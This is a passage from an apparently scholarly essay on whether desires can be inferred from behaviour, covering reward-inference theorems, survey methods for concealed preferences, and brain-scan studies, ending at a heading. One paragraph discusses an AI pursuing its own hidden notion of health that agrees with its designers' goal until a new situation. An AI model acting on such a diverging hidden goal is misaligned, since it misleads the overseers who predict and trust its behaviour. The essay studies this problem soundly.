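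### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference won't work for inferring an agent's desires from its behaviour. They measure something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

They begin with three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy $\pi$ and are plainly useless to anyone trying to help:

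- $(p_\pi, 0)$: the agent wants nothing, and its planner carries out $\pi$ regardless.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$: the agent gets 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner greedily takes the highest immediate reward.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: the agent loses 1 whenever it does what $\pi$ prescribes, and its planner greedily takes the lowest immediate reward.

According to the first two, nobody ever makes a mistake. According to the third, everything anyone does is a mistake.

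The shortest program for each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits the agent's policy. Adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" to that shortest program produces a program for the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If the simplest pair takes a million bits, a degenerate one might take a million and a few hundred.

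The same reasoning applies to reversing a pair. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If the tea-drinker is correctly described by a pair consisting of her desires and the way she acts on them, reversing both gives another pair that fits her behaviour equally well and is about as complex, but in which she wants the opposite of what she actually wants.

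All of this is proved, but only for programming languages in which these basic operations are short. The condition is needed because somebody could design a language in which the correct pair was a single symbol and every other pair took pages. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't single out the correct pair, because the pair with the empty reward runs about as fast as the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex wouldn't help either, because a theorist could use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

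Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the *reasonable* pair, the one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They acknowledge that their arguments for this are mostly qualitative, since anyone who could define "reasonable" precisely would probably have solved the problem already.

One argument is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail about the agent's mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair must include the size of this effect for each person and each product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A second argument is that judgements of rationality vary too much to follow from behaviour alone. Americans and Indians explain the same actions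 differently, and a person's view of their own values can depend on the order of a researcher's questions. A third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer desires from behaviour without finding one.

### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann add a case in which both explanations are ordinary, because the self-defeating tea-drinker is so odd that the problem can seem contrived. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, three kings and two tens, and only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have that hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, matching his bet so that they both show their cards.

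Alice's decision to call is consistent with at least two different desires. She may want money, in which case she works out the odds from the cards, concludes that Bob probably doesn't have four tens, and calls in order to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, in which case she reads his confidence as a sign that he does have them, and calls so that he can enjoy beating her. The two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is a sensible way to pursue either one, given how she judges Bob's hand in each case.

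If Alice were a computer program, reading her code would seem to reveal what she wants, although her action didn't. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, and a brain has no such labels.

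The poker case is weaker evidence about complete policies than the theorem, because Alice's desire for Bob is concealed and one hand is very little data. The paper concedes that people would normally find out what Alice wanted by watching her in other circumstances, such as a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. It adds that anyone who drew that conclusion would already be assuming a lot about how people's actions relate to what they want.

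An older example by Armstrong suggests that reading an agent's code isn't always enough to determine its desires. A simple agent's entire program is to press one button repeatedly until an outsider presses a button marked X, then switch to another, and switch back if the outsider presses X again. Pressing X might be coercive brain surgery that stops the agent from pursuing what it wants, or it might free the agent from a constraint or change what gives it pleasure. An observer who knows everything about the agent's behaviour and workings still can't say which. One reader replied that for a living creature the answer would depend on whether pressing X damaged it, which biologists could investigate. That seems right for real animals, but the biologists would have to bring in a view about what counts as damage.

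### What people assume about each other

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. An example might be that people are better than chance at getting what they want.

People disagree about how many such assumptions a machine would need. In the discussion of Armstrong's example, one reader said he had taken a knife from the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich with it instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to reject the theory that he always does the opposite of what he wants, along with many similar theories, and that a few more obvious constraints would leave mostly harmless candidates. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. But a vast number remain, and he thought that anyone who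 added enough constraints to exclude the bad ones would end up writing out the right one by hand.

Obvious assumptions about how desires relate to behaviour can lead to false conclusions in cases that matter, even if they correctly rule out a tea-drinker hating tea. Suppose that people's actions are, for reasons they don't understand, making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A machine that assumed people are better than chance at getting what they want would conclude that they wanted the terrible future.

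Researchers build better planners by hand. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that people put extra weight on the present, and some newer methods allow for this. Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study in which a wrong planner could cause large errors in the inferred reward function, and the errors shrank as the planner improved. Researchers can therefore infer rewards more accurately by adding knowledge about how people choose, but they have to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the policy.

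### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who works on risks from AI, objected that the argument against simplicity would also count against using it in physics. Physicists explain the events $E$ that make up the history of the universe by finding laws $L$ and initial conditions $C$ such that $L(C) = E$. There are degenerate explanations here too, such as one in which the initial conditions are empty and the laws just specify that $E$ happens. Adding a few symbols to the correct explanation produces this one, so it is also close to the simplest. But it is useless for answering questions about what might have been, because it implies that $E$ would have happened even if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. Yet few people conclude that simplicity can't guide physicists to the right laws.

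Kokotajlo also pointed out that the reasonable pair might itself be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. People's brains may contain something like wants and a flawed way of pursuing them, in which case a short program for their behaviour might have to include both. The degenerate pairs would then contain the reasonable pair plus a little extra, and strictly preferring the simplest pair would select the reasonable one. This is consistent with the theorems. To rule it out, an argument would have to show that some other way of generating the behaviour is shorter. Showing that the reasonable pair is very complex isn't enough, because human behaviour is very complex too.

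Armstrong accepted that the first half of the argument has much stronger formal support than the second. But he replied that a reasonable pair contains more than is needed to produce behaviour, because it also specifies which actions are mistakes. For instance, it is a mistake to pay more for chocolate because of the last digits of your social security number, but not because it tastes better. The program for a reasonable pair must generate this information as well as the behaviour, so it will be longer than the degenerate programs unless there is a short way to calculate which actions are mistakes from the behaviour, and nobody has found one.

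Kokotajlo thought this assumed what Armstrong needed to prove, and the question of which program is shortest does seem open. The reversed pair is harder for him to answer. He replied that any physical theory can also be rewritten with two changes that cancel out, and that physicists sensibly prefer the version without them. But a program that picks the highest number is no longer than one that picks the lowest, so it isn't clear which pair is the original. Physicists also lose little by choosing wrongly between two theories that agree about everything, while a machine that chose the reversed pair would work against everything its user wanted.

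Armstrong's other, more radical answer is that dividing a person into a planner and a reward function is a stance an observer adopts for a purpose, much like Dennett's intentional stance, and not a natural fact about the person. Dennett's purpose is to predict behaviour, while *preferences as an instinctive stance* gives its purpose as finding out what people prefer so that someone can satisfy those preferences. Even with unlimited data and reasoning power, an observer of a human being would still have to decide which parts of the person to serve and which to correct, whereas a physicist with the same advantages would have nothing left to do.

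Kokotajlo partly agreed, suspecting that simplicity is insufficient but for different reasons from the paper's. He thought better theories of the brain would probably describe many components that don't divide neatly into wants and ways of pursuing them, and people may never stop arguing about which ones a machine should be faithful to.

### A planner that ignores part of the reward

As in the loose-wires story, a filter that blocks a desire is part of the planner. If $X$ is the part of the reward that gets through and $Y$ is the part that the filter blocks, then

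$$p(X + Y) = p(X).$$

Suppose that $X$ gives the tea-drinker 2 for tea and 1 for coffee, and that a blocked desire $Y$ adds 5 for coffee. Her full reward function, $X + Y$, then gives 2 for tea and 6 for coffee. Her filter removes $Y$ before she plans, so she chooses tea, and would switch to coffee only if tea carried an added penalty of more than 1. A machine that maximised $X$ would bring her tea, while one that maximised $X + Y$ would bring her coffee.

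Comparing two settings can't detect $Y$. The comparison can distinguish $R$ from $R'$ because, although they lead to the same behaviour in one setting, they lead to different behaviour in the other. But if her filter is complete, the equation above holds in every setting, so $X$ and $X + Y$ always predict the same behaviour, including how often she slips. An observer who wrongly assumed that she had no filter would find that $X$ fitted both settings perfectly and would have no reason to look further.

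Skalse and colleagues generalise this by grouping together all reward functions that lead to the same data. Anything an observer calculates from the data is then the same for every reward function in a group. $X$ and $X + Y$ are in the same group, and so is $X$ plus anything else the filter would block. An observer therefore can't even tell from the woman's policy whether her blocked desire is for coffee or for a different career.

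Her policy is consistent with two descriptions. She may want coffee but have a planner that blocks this desire, or she may want tea and have no blocked desire. If Armstrong is right that dividing an agent into a planner and a reward function is only a way of interpreting it, there may be no fact about which description is correct. Someone who believes in blocked desires therefore needs something inside her to make it true that she wants coffee and that her planner ignores this desire.

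### What behaviour predicts about new choices

An observer who only wants to know what an agent will do next is in a much better position. This observer has to infer the agent's actions in new situations from its actions in situations already seen. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much can be predicted this way. They assume that the agent has a model of what causes what, that it chooses the best action according to that model, and that the model is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

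Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects whether patients recover, and 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Among these patients, treatment 1 cures everyone (40% of all patients) and treatment 0 cures half (20% of all patients). Now suppose every patient takes another drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will the AI choose?

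The original 40% are unchanged, and they contribute 20 percentage points to treatment 1's overall lead. The other 60% used to have different blood pressure, so the observer has no record of what the AI thinks would happen to them at the new level. It might believe that treatment 1 would cure them all and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. Overall, it might put treatment 1 ahead by as much as 80 points or behind by as much as 40, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose. But the records do rule out the AI believing that treatment 1 is worse by, say, 50 points.

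In other cases the observer can predict the choice. If 90% of patients already had that level of blood pressure and treatment 1 was ahead by 20 points among them, measured as a share of all patients, the unknown 10% couldn't reverse the result. Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are exact, meaning that whenever the inequality fails, the observer can construct two models that fit all the records but lead to different choices. Watching the agent in more environments narrows the bounds. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, they can't rule out any choice.

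Even in a familiar environment, behaviour does not determine some of the agent's beliefs. For example, one common definition counts a decision as fair to a person if the outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group, such as a different sex. Behaviour alone cannot establish whether an AI believes its own decisions are unfair in this sense, because there is always a model that fits the behaviour and in which the decisions are fair. Behaviour does place limits on how much harm the AI believes its decisions cause.

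These results also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that pursues its own notion of health instead of the one its designers measure. If patients who are healthy by the designers' measure are also healthy by the AI's at least 90% of the time, then after the new drug the AI might consider treatment 1 better by up to 82 points or worse by up to 64. If nothing connects the two notions, the observer can't rule anything out. A completely blocked desire would never make such a prediction wrong, but a goal that has agreed with the expected one in every situation so far could, if it leads to a different choice in the next.

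## Bringing out concealed desires by changing the circumstances of choice

An observer who suspects a concealed desire can often create circumstances that would reveal it. If the accountant says she likes her job when her manager might be listening, a friend can ask her again where the manager can't hear. Changing the circumstances is the best practical reply to anyone who insists on internal evidence. Most suppression depends on who is watching and the consequences of being honest, and an observer can change both without a brain scanner.

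The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting one's wants under perceived social pressure. If enough people do this, a policy that most of them dislike can look popular. Kuran used this idea to explain why the Soviet Union declined so quickly. People who falsify a preference may also have to misrepresent what they know. An accountant who pretends to be content, for example, might have to pretend not to know what other firms pay.

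According to *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), people misreport a sensitive matter only if four conditions hold. They have someone in mind, they think that person could find out their answer, they think they know which answer that person wants, and they expect a different answer to bring them some harm, such as embarrassment, a fine or prison. An observer who removes any one of these conditions should therefore get an honest answer. The person they have in mind can also be themselves, which is much harder to deal with.

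### List experiments

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of a firm's accountants would like to leave the profession. She divides them at random into two groups. Everyone in the first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and reports how many are true of them, but not which. The second group does the same with those four statements plus "I would leave accountancy if I could". Because the groups were chosen at random, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, the extra statement added 0.3 per person, so about 30% want to leave.

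Someone in the second group who answers "three" does not reveal what she thinks of the sensitive statement. Only an answer of zero or five would, so researchers pick harmless statements that seldom go together.

*The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2017) used this method in an online survey that was already anonymous. In November 2012, the researchers recruited 2,516 people and randomly assigned them to answer eight sensitive questions either directly or through lists.

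| Answer | Asked directly | Estimated from lists | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not heterosexual | 11.3% | 18.6% | 7.3 (3.6) |
| Attracted to own sex | 13.9% | 15.3% | 1.3 (3.6) |
| Has had a same-sex sexual experience | 17.2% | 27.4% | 10.1 (3.8) |
| Opposes same-sex marriage | 18.8% | 23.0% | 4.2 (3.2) |
| Not happy to have a gay manager | 16.2% | 27.0% | 10.8 (3.8) |
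| Hiring discrimination shouldn't be illegal | 14.4% | 24.7% | 10.3 (3.3) |
| Opposes adoption by gay people | 12.9% | 18.8% | 5.9 (3.4) |
| Gay people can change if they choose | 22.2% | 15.2% | −7.0 (3.5) |

The true difference usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the share of the sample hiding that they aren't heterosexual could be anywhere from almost zero to 14%. The sample also doesn't represent the country, since half the participants were 26 or younger and fewer than one in six were Republicans. Still, some people apparently hid being gay while others hid their hostility to gay people, presumably with different listeners in mind. There was hardly any concealment on the question about attraction, which comes closest to asking about a desire. Coffman and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken it to mean attraction *only* to their own sex.

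The gaps can be much larger when honesty is dangerous. In June and November 2020, political scientists ran two surveys of about 2,000 people each in China, matching the samples to the census by age, gender, income and province. When asked directly, about 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, and between 85% and 89% agreed that China's system of government is best. The estimates from the lists were between 65% and 70% for Xi and just over half for the system of government. The lists also suggested that nearly 40% wouldn't protest because they feared the consequences. When asked directly in June, 64% said they wouldn't protest, and only 8% of those gave fear as the reason.

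An earlier list experiment in China, carried out face to face, found no concealment. But interviewers in such surveys report that people sometimes count the statements on their fingers, which can reveal the answers the method is meant to hide.

### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed another way to protect people's answers in 1965. In a later and simpler version, each accountant secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she says "yes" whatever she wants. If it lands tails, she truthfully says whether she would like to leave. Suppose that 65% say "yes". About 50% had to say it because of the coin. The other 15% must come from the half who answered truthfully, and 15 out of 50 is 30%. In general, if a share $\lambda$ say "yes", the share who want to leave is

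$$\pi = 2\lambda - 1.$$

In this example, a "yes" raises the chance that a particular accountant wants to leave only from 30% to 46%, which is 0.30 divided by 0.65. But a "no" shows that she doesn't want to, provided she followed the rules. Warner's original design avoids this. She secretly rolls a die and says whether "I want to leave" is true if she gets a six, or whether "I don't want to leave" is true if she gets anything else. If 30% want to leave, the share who say "yes" is

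$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.3 + \tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.7 = 0.633,$$

and a researcher who sees 63.3% can work backwards to the 30%. Neither answer is now conclusive about anyone.

Researchers can seldom check such estimates, because they would need to know the truth already. They were able to do so in Mississippi, where voters decided in 2011 on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that 44% planned to oppose it, but 57.6% voted against it. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, later had interviewers phone 2,655 people whom official records listed as having voted. The researchers chose 19 counties where they expected a lot of concealment, and where 65.3% had voted "no".

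When asked directly, only 30% admitted to voting "no". Many others refused to answer or said they didn't know, but even among those who answered "yes" or "no", only 40% said "no". The list experiment did little better. On average, people said that 1.544 of four harmless statements were true of them, and 2.106 when the list also included having voted "yes". The difference implies that 56% voted "yes" and 44% voted "no".

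With the coin, 68.5% of those who answered said "yes". Doubling that and subtracting one gives 37% for the amendment and 63% against, which is very close to the real result. However, some people seem not to have followed the instructions. When asked how an earlier practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads. If some of them never tossed a coin and behaved as if it were heads, the estimate of "no" votes drops to about 55%, which is still much better than the estimate from asking directly.

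The secret ballot itself brings out concealed preferences. People who wouldn't tell an interviewer that they opposed the amendment had already voted against it in secret, so their behaviour had expressed their preference.

### Noise and artefacts

The privacy of a list experiment comes at a high price. If $N$ people take part, $V$ is the variance of the harmless count and $C$ is its covariance with the sensitive answer, then the variance of the estimate is

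$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi) + 4V + 4C}{N-1}.$$

Blair and colleagues find that $V$ is typically about 0.75 and $C$ about 0.025. With $\pi$ at one half, the numerator is 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35, nearly all of it from the harmless statements. If misreporting shifts the answers to a direct question by ten points, the corresponding figure is 0.24. The variance of the list estimate is therefore about 14 times as large, and a researcher would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

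A survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election illustrates the problem. One group's list included receiving money from a party or politician, and another's included voting for one because of such money. The average number of items people said applied to them was 1.73 with neither statement, 1.93 with the first and 1.96 with the second. Taken literally, these differences mean that 20% received money and 23% were swayed by it, which is impossible because nobody can be swayed by money they never got. Each estimate has a standard error of about five points, so a three-point contradiction is unsurprising.

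A direct question can thus give a more accurate estimate than a list experiment, even if some people answer dishonestly, because its results are less noisy. According to the *Errata* to Blair and colleagues' paper, a list experiment with 1,000 people is the better choice only if misreporting would shift the direct answers by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues collected, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have done better. Researchers can halve the variance by giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement in only one of them. In *Unbiased and Accurate*, Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025) tested a "ballot-bag" survey about irregular migration in Egypt. Its estimates were close to those of a list experiment but much less noisy.

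A larger sample can't help if adding a statement changes how people treat the rest of the list. Gelman (2014) worries that the length of a list could affect the answers, for instance if people don't like to tick off many items. Research in Russia provides some evidence of this. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin’s popularity real?*, estimated from lists in early 2015 that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within ten points of the estimate from direct questions. Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues, in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022 and found a gap of 10 to 20 points between the two methods. But placebo experiments suggested that the lists were artificially lowering the estimates.

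The same effect could account for part of the gap in China, where a lower count also looks like hidden opposition. Fear of online surveillance may have pushed the Chinese estimates the other way, and nobody knows which error is larger. Deflation might also explain some of the results on sexuality. Coffman and colleagues' list included the statement "I consider myself to be heterosexual", so anyone who undercounted would look like someone hiding that they were not heterosexual. The list results suggested concealment on all five questions where "no" was the sensitive answer, but were mixed on the three where it was "yes". However, Coffman and colleagues also tried eight placebo statements that people had little reason to lie about, and seven produced no significant effect, which is evidence against deflation.

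Concealment varies a lot by topic. Blair and colleagues estimate that people overstate their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 percentage points on average and understate vote buying by 8. But across 16 studies where researchers expected people to hide prejudice against gay people, the average understatement was 1 point, with an interval from 8 points of understatement to 6 of overstatement. Coffman and colleagues' ten-point gaps look unusual by comparison. People may be more candid about their prejudices than researchers assume, the lists may not reassure them, or false answers in opposite directions may cancel out. If 10% of a firm's accountants hide a wish to leave and another 10% feign one to fit in with colleagues who complain, direct questions will give the right total.

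### Response times and implicit associations

Other methods give each person a score. As the tea-and-coffee case illustrated, response times can show how strongly someone prefers the option she picks. Psychologists also use them in *implicit association tests*. In a version with one target, the accountant sorts words by pressing one of two keys. In the first round, she presses one key for pleasant words and words about accountancy, and the other for unpleasant words. In the second round, words about accountancy share a key with the unpleasant words instead. If she is faster in the second round, she presumably associates accountancy more with unpleasant things than with pleasant ones.

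Scores on the Implicit Association Test predict conduct only weakly. A 2009 review led by Anthony Greenwald, the psychologist who introduced the test, found an average correlation of 0.27 between people's scores and their behaviour or judgements. A 2013 review led by Fred Oswald found about half that for tests on race and ethnicity. Scores therefore account for about 7% of the variation in behaviour or judgements by the first estimate and about 2% by the second. Correlations this small can be useful to a researcher comparing thousands of people, but they are of little use to someone trying to help one person.

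An association can also exist without the corresponding desire. The accountant may link her profession with dullness because she has heard the jokes, even if she doesn't want to leave. In a dictatorship, people may be quick to pair the government with pleasant words because the threat of punishment has made this automatic. The test also offers no anonymity to someone who fears that the state is watching her computer.

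Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't ask about the sensitive matter. Interviewers asked 1,841 of the Mississippi voters to rate their governor, after telling about half of them that he had campaigned for the amendment. Lower ratings from those who were told would suggest that people opposed the amendment. The estimate was close to the actual vote, though its standard error was about twice that of the coin method. It again describes a group rather than any individual voter.

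### What these methods can't reach

If the firm learns that 30% of its accountants want to leave, it can improve conditions for everybody. But a machine trying to help one accountant has learned only that about 30% of people like her want to leave. It could ask her to toss the coin and answer repeatedly. Someone who doesn't want to leave would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of saying "yes" ten times in a row, so after ten answers the machine would be almost certain whether she wants to leave. But then the coin would no longer protect her, and if she realised this, she would have the same reason to lie as before.

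The surveys also work only if people know what they want and will admit it when it is safe. A man who can't admit to himself that he is attracted to men will leave that statement out of his count, even though the list hides his answer from the interviewer. His desire may still be concealed rather than blocked, because he might act on it if he moved to another city and fell in love. To find it, an observer would have to vary his opportunities as well as his privacy, much as researchers vary what an AI model believes about its situation to separate its possible motives.

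New circumstances can change a desire instead of revealing it. In four surveys in Russia, giving people different information about Putin's popularity changed how much they supported him. The researchers added list experiments and concluded that people's support had really changed, not just what they were willing to say. Someone who learns that half her colleagues want to leave may likewise start wanting to leave. Blair and colleagues assume that each person has one true answer, which the survey either obtains or doesn't. If the accountant's wishes depend on whom she last talked to, her public and private answers can differ without her concealing anything.

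None of these methods would detect a blocked desire. If 30% of the firm's accountants had a completely blocked wish to leave, both groups in the list experiment would average 2.0, just as they would if nobody wanted to leave.

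## What brain measurements have shown about unexpressed preferences

Neuroscientists have been predicting people's preferences from brain activity for about two decades, with modest success. The preferences in these studies went unexpressed for different reasons. Some volunteers hadn't yet had the chance to choose, others could gain money by lying, and some patients couldn't move. None of these people is quite like the accountant who would never reveal that she wants to leave.

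### Preferences nobody has asked about

Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough guide to how active each part of the brain is. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) cites reviews covering more than 200 datasets that connect the value people place on things with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the ventral striatum, deeper in the brain. The connection holds for snacks, money, charities and political preferences. Researchers then tried to infer people's choices from their brain activity.

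In *Choice from Non-Choice* (2011), Ifat Levy and colleagues scanned the brains of 12 people while showing them 20 consumer items, one at a time, without asking them to choose between them. Afterwards, each person chose between every pair of items, twice. The researchers predicted that people would choose whichever item had produced more brain activity, and were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the pairs ranked furthest apart by brain activity, they were right 83% of the time. The predictions used no record of the person's own choices.

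Watching people choose predicts their later choices much better. When the volunteers faced the same pair again, they switched only 9.3% of the time, so an observer who had seen the first choice could predict the second with 91% accuracy.

Webb and colleagues, who include Levy's original team, reanalysed the data to find the source of the errors. The larger the difference in activity, the more likely people were to choose the favoured item and the less likely they were to switch. A control region in the visual part of the brain showed no such pattern. But measurement error accounted for over 95% of the variance in the model, though the researchers' method probably overstates this figure. Even with the size of the differences taken into account, the scans predicted choices barely as well as the items' prices and quality ratings. Combining the scans with the prices and ratings improved the predictions,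 so the scans seem to contain some information that the prices and ratings don't.

A different team, led by the economist Alec Smith, published *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* in 2014. Their volunteers looked at snack foods before choosing between them. The researchers used a statistical method that searched the whole brain for useful signals, rather than relying on two areas picked in advance. When they fitted it to some of a person's choices and tested it on the rest, it was right 61% of the time. They also predicted the choices of new groups of people. This matters for someone like the accountant, because a model that must first be fitted to her own choices between careers can't reveal much about a career she never chooses. But a good prediction for a group can still be wrong about any particular member.

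Brain activity can predict people's preferences even when they aren't paying attention to what they're shown. Anita Tusche, Stefan Bode and John-Dylan Haynes (2010) showed pictures of cars to volunteers, some of whom were busy with a demanding visual task. The volunteers' brain activity predicted with about 75% accuracy which cars they later said they would buy, and the predictions were about as accurate for the distracted volunteers as for the others.

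Alexander Genevsky and colleagues (2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, helped to forecast which projects would raise enough money from the public weeks later, but the volunteers' own decisions did not. Perhaps everybody has a similar first reaction to a project, and then decides for reasons that differ from person to person. If so, the scan detected an attraction that some of the volunteers felt and overrode. However, the same activity also predicted the volunteers' own decisions from one project to the next, so the attraction still showed in their choices.

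People expressed all these preferences soon after the scan, when the researchers asked them what they wanted. The researchers scored the scanner by how often its readings matched those answers. This is a sensible way to test a scanner, but a wish that nobody acts on would count as a false alarm, as in the study of funeral homes.

### When honesty is expensive

A harder test is to scan people who have a reason to lie. Suppose the residents of a building are deciding whether to hire a guard. If those who say they value the guard most must pay the most, everyone has a reason to understate how much they value him, and the building may not hire one. Economists call this the free-rider problem. They have proved that no rules based only on what people report can, at the same time, always provide the guard when he is worth the cost, make honesty everyone's best strategy, raise exactly the money required,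 and leave nobody expecting to lose by taking part.

The proof assumes that the rule-makers know only what people tell them. Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, therefore added a brain scan. Ten volunteers each completed 50 rounds in a scanner. In each round, they saw how much an imaginary public good was worth to them, either up to \$2 or between \$8 and \$10, then reported a high or a low value as a member of a group of 5 to 25 people. The group got the good if the reported values added up to more than its cost, set at \$5 per member. A computer program estimated from each volunteer's brain activity whether their value was high or low, and anyone whose report differed from the estimate paid a higher tax.

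A simplified version shows why the program needn't be very accurate. Let $s$ be what a person with a high value saves by reporting a low one, $F$ the fine for disagreeing with the scan, and $q$ the probability that the scan is right. An honest person is fined when the scan is wrong and a liar when it is right, so lying adds

$$qF - (1-q)F = (2q-1)F$$

to the average fine. Honesty pays if this is more than $s$. At 55% accuracy, $2q-1$ is 0.1, so a fine of more than ten times the saving is enough. The drawback is that honest people would also be fined 45% of the time, and they might prefer not to take part. In the actual experiment, honesty was the best strategy for everyone once accuracy exceeded 55%. Above 60%, everyone could also expect to gain by taking part.

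The volunteers heard that the program had been 60% accurate in an earlier experiment. With them it was only 56% accurate, which is hard to distinguish from guessing given the standard error of four points. Yet people with high values reported them honestly 99.5% of the time, and people with low values 96.5% of the time. Their groups achieved 93% of the greatest possible benefit, whereas the best rules without a scanner would have achieved 23%.

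People were therefore honest because they believed the scanner worked. They got no feedback during the experiment, and the researchers analysed the scans only afterwards, so a machine that recorded nothing would have drawn the same reports from anyone who trusted it. Psychologists have long used this effect. In 1971, Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described the "bogus pipeline", an impressive machine that supposedly measures people's real attitudes and so discourages lying. Krajbich and colleagues didn't deceive anyone, and they needed an informative signal. But their scanner brought out concealed preferences mainly by encouraging honesty, as a secret ballot does. They note that a simpler signal, such as pupil dilation, might work as well.

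The experimenters also assigned the volunteers their preferences, and the program used brain activity from the moment the dollar figure appeared on the screen. It may have detected little more than a reaction to a large or small number. The method also wouldn't help someone with a blocked desire. She would sincerely report that she didn't want the thing, and she would be fined if the scan correctly detected that she wanted it.

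In Caltech's announcement of the study, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, goes further and suggests that a government might scan a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote on whether to fund it. This would work only if the brain valued highways the way it values snacks, which is doubtful. Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, studied environmental proposals, which people normally can't buy. Economists estimate their value by asking people what they would pay. Participants' answers did not correlate with activity in the brain's valuation areas, either individually or as a group. In some participants, they correlated instead with activity in an area associated with cognitive control and changing strategies.

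Maybe these people had no settled value for the proposals and made one up when asked, much as Dennett's diner names a number of baked beans. Or maybe they did care about the environment, and the brain represents this kind of caring somewhere else. The correlations are consistent with both explanations. A wish to leave one's profession may well be more like a view about a wetland than a craving for crisps, so the accountant could want to leave without the usual valuation areas showing it.

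### Wanting without liking

Desire may also not be a single quantity that a scanner can measure. Over decades of research, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting and liking can each occur in the brain without the other.

Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, so researchers can use these reactions to measure liking. In the 1980s, Berridge and colleagues studied rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical that neuroscientists then widely believed to produce pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food in front of them. But the rats still licked their lips as much as ever when researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food but don't seem to enjoy it more.

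Something similar happens in people. Some patients who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively, and often stop when their doctors reduce the dose. Berridge argues that addiction makes the wanting system oversensitive, so an addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before. He distinguishes this kind of wanting, a cue-triggered pull towards a reward, from wanting in the ordinary sense of having a goal. Frankfurt's addict may want the drug in the first sense and want to give it up in the second.

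The difference between wanting and liking is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from behaviour. If the pull of a drug drives most of what an addict does, the reward function that best fits his behaviour will describe that pull. A machine that maximised it would keep him supplied with a drug that he no longer enjoys and hopes to quit. Brain scans don't automatically solve this problem. Wanting and liking usually go together when a healthy volunteer chooses snacks, so activity in the ventral striatum, one of dopamine's main targets, could reflect either, even if it predicts the choice.

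Theories of desire also differ over this split. The rats without dopamine enjoyed sugar but did nothing to get it. They had stopped wanting it according to an action-based theory, but still wanted it according to a pleasure-based one. So if a scan showed that the accountant would love making furniture but felt no urge to, neuroscientists could agree about every detail of the scan and still disagree about whether she wants to make furniture.

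All of these desires left some trace in behaviour. Berridge discovered that wanting and liking can occur separately by watching what animals work for and how their faces react. Reactions that people don't notice in themselves also leave traces in behaviour. Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger (2005) flashed happy or angry faces at volunteers too briefly for them to see. Thirsty volunteers poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces, although they reported feeling no different. If they had a desire they couldn't report, it showed in how much they drank.

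### People who cannot move

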